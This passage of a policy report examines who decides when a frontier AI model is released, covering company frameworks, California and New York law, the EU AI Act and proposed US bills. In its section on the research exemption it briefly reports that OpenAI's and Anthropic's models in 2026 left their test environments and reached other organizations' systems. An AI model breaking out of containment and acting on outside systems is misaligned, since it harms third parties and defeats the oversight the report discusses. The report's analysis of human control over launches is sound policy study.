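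The last part of the clause covers changes to the rules themselves, which are the easiest way around the other parts. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but leadership makes the final decision through the ordinary process. The company's newer governance framework is somewhat stricter. Important changes go to the board committee for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Publication lets outsiders object, but by then a model may already have launched under the new rule, which the last part of the clause would prevent.

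## What the law requires of a launch decision

A company can rewrite its own launch rules, so their strength depends partly on the law behind them. The laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union require developers to assess severe risks and explain how they do it, but they do not require a person, rather than an automated process, to approve a model's release. Some provisions are written as if people are in charge, and a few make it harder for a company to abandon a promise of human review.

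### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *SB 53*, the bill that became the Act, requires these companies to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use it extensively in-house.

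The clause presupposes a decision but doesn't specify who makes it. A company could satisfy this part of the law by publishing and following a rule that its software reviews the results and releases any model that scores below every threshold.

The Act has more force when a large developer has promised human review, because the developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework requires a safety officer's approval, launching without that approval breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small for a company that expects to earn far more by launching early.

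The company can also change the commitments in its framework. After a "material modification", a term the law does not define, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It could apparently drop the requirement for the officer's approval, launch the next day, and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The report does not have to name whoever approved the launch or mention that a reviewer objected. The Act does protect reviewers and other employees responsible for managing safety risks if they alert the authorities to a specific and substantial danger. But its definition of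 catastrophic risk, much like OpenAI's newer definition of severe harm, covers only a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

New York came closer to restricting the decision itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it didn't specify who had to make that decision. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that removed the ban and aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

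The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. New York's financial regulator can also write rules under the Act, so it might later ask for more detail about how companies approve a launch. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law that also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

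### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these duties took effect on August 2, 2025 and currently apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

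The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a go/no-go decision. Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and judging the model against them. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable. The criteria can be measurable levels of ability with a safety margin, so software could in principle apply them.

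But the code also requires companies to assign responsibility for these risks at every level, including the board and senior management. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the company must justify its finding that the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed and state whether outsiders contributed. An official could learn from this report that nobody had examined the model and ask why. The code therefore comes closer than California's law to requiring a human decision, though none of the people responsible for the risk has to study the model before its release.

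Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions, one for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on having comparable benchmark scores.

The second exemption saves developers from repeating the same work for every minor update. But it also makes the choice of reference class a legal question, and the first argument comes from the developer, who has an interest in the answer. Saturated tests make this problem worse, because models that score 98% and 99% can differ greatly in ability. A regulator who accepted the comparison could excuse a first-of-kind model from the outside check it most needed. However, small increases in risk cannot build up through a chain of exemptions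 as long as the older model went through a full assessment.

### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 22

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, although people often cite it as a general requirement for human oversight. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system, and the article mentions automation bias. An employer's staff could reject a hiring tool's ranking, but Article 14 does not determine who at the developer approves the tool for sale.

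The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up a signed declaration, before the system goes on the market, that it meets the Act's requirements. The declaration must give the name and function of the person who signed it. Certifying compliance is different from judging whether the launch is wise. General-purpose models need this declaration only if they form part of a high-risk system.

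Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automated refusal of a loan can qualify. Releasing a model can affect millions of people, but it is a decision about a product rather than about any one of them.

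Article 22 of the GDPR is a useful precedent for dealing with nominal human review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A law on AI launches could adopt the same principle, so that a manager who routinely approved whatever passed the tests would not count as the decision-maker.

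### The exemption for research

The AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption became a practical problem in 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models left their test environments and reached other organizations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing.

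The companies can reasonably argue from the wording that the exemption applies, because these models were undergoing tests and the exemption does not depend on whether a test goes well. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can reply that they meant to test in a closed environment, while a regulator can point out that the tests affected real computers. The Act was not written with accidental real-world tests in mind, so either reading is possible.

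The regulator could also argue more broadly that a blanket exemption for everything before release would be hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble and the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The preamble says developers should evaluate the most capable models before first putting them on the market, and the guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run. One way to resolve this is to exempt the research itself but still hold the developer responsible, once it sells the model, for having evaluated it properly. That would cover an ordinary launch, but not a dangerous model that the company used only in-house.

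### Government pressure without a licensing law

No U.S. federal law requires approval for a new AI model, but the government influenced several launches in 2026. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration reportedly cleared a wider release in July.

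*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without Congress's authority. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But it objects that the government keeps its framework secret, so an official could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's for political reasons. It recommends that Congress require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court.

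The administration has since sought commitments from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a court could not punish a company under it for launching against an auditor's advice.

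### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing.

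| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Senate bill | House discussion draft | Revised House bill |
| Who tests the model | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers |
| Government's role in a launch | Must approve it | Sets standards and can block it | Can block it, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Does the final decision leave the company? | Yes, for a decision to release | Partly, through an outside veto | Only if the government steps in |

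Suppose 20 models are ready for release in a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine 12. If each launch needs approval, the other eight have to wait, and the delay falls on companies and their customers. If the regulator can only block launches, those eight can go out unexamined, which leaves the risk with anyone a dangerous model might harm.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act's main advantage is that a company would have to justify a launch to someone who does not profit from it. Competition would also matter less, because rivals would need approval too. The company could still decide not to launch an approved model, so people inside it would keep their veto.

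The objections are delay and the concentration of power. According to Hashim, the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That could reduce political favoritism if the law included published criteria and a right to go to court, or entrench it otherwise.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The evaluators could examine a model before the company's own staff used it widely, and they would rely less on summaries than NASA's outside reviewers did. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which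 would give executives a stronger financial reason to delay deployment.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to accept what the staff consider normal, as NASA's engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage. The draft also gives the regulator very broad powers, including the power to limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim considers the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Anthropic introduced four models in its Mythos line between April and November 2026.

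A clause in the SAFE draft would let the regulator require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The clause might also support a rule requiring human review of major launches, although the regulator would first have to define "meaningful" clearly enough to exclude reviews done only as a formality.

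The FRONTIER Act changes the launch decision least. The original bill would have required developers to publish a report by the time they deployed a model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for that version. The regulator would have licensed the independent verifiers, and each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version.

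Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government cannot simply run the necessary tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article defending an earlier draft, gives the reason as "because the tests don't exist yet". Several competing verifiers might develop better tests than one agency would. But if companies can choose and pay their own verifiers, strict verifiers may lose business to lenient ones. Under the earlier draft, a verifier who found a product too dangerous could not block its deployment directly. A state or federal attorney general could ask a court to do so, and a judge would have made the final decision.

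Moving the launch decision from a company to a regulator does not guarantee that a person will make it. A regulator with few staff and hundreds of test results might also approve any model that passes the tests. Congress could guard against that by requiring a named official to examine each first-of-kind model and give written reasons for approving it.
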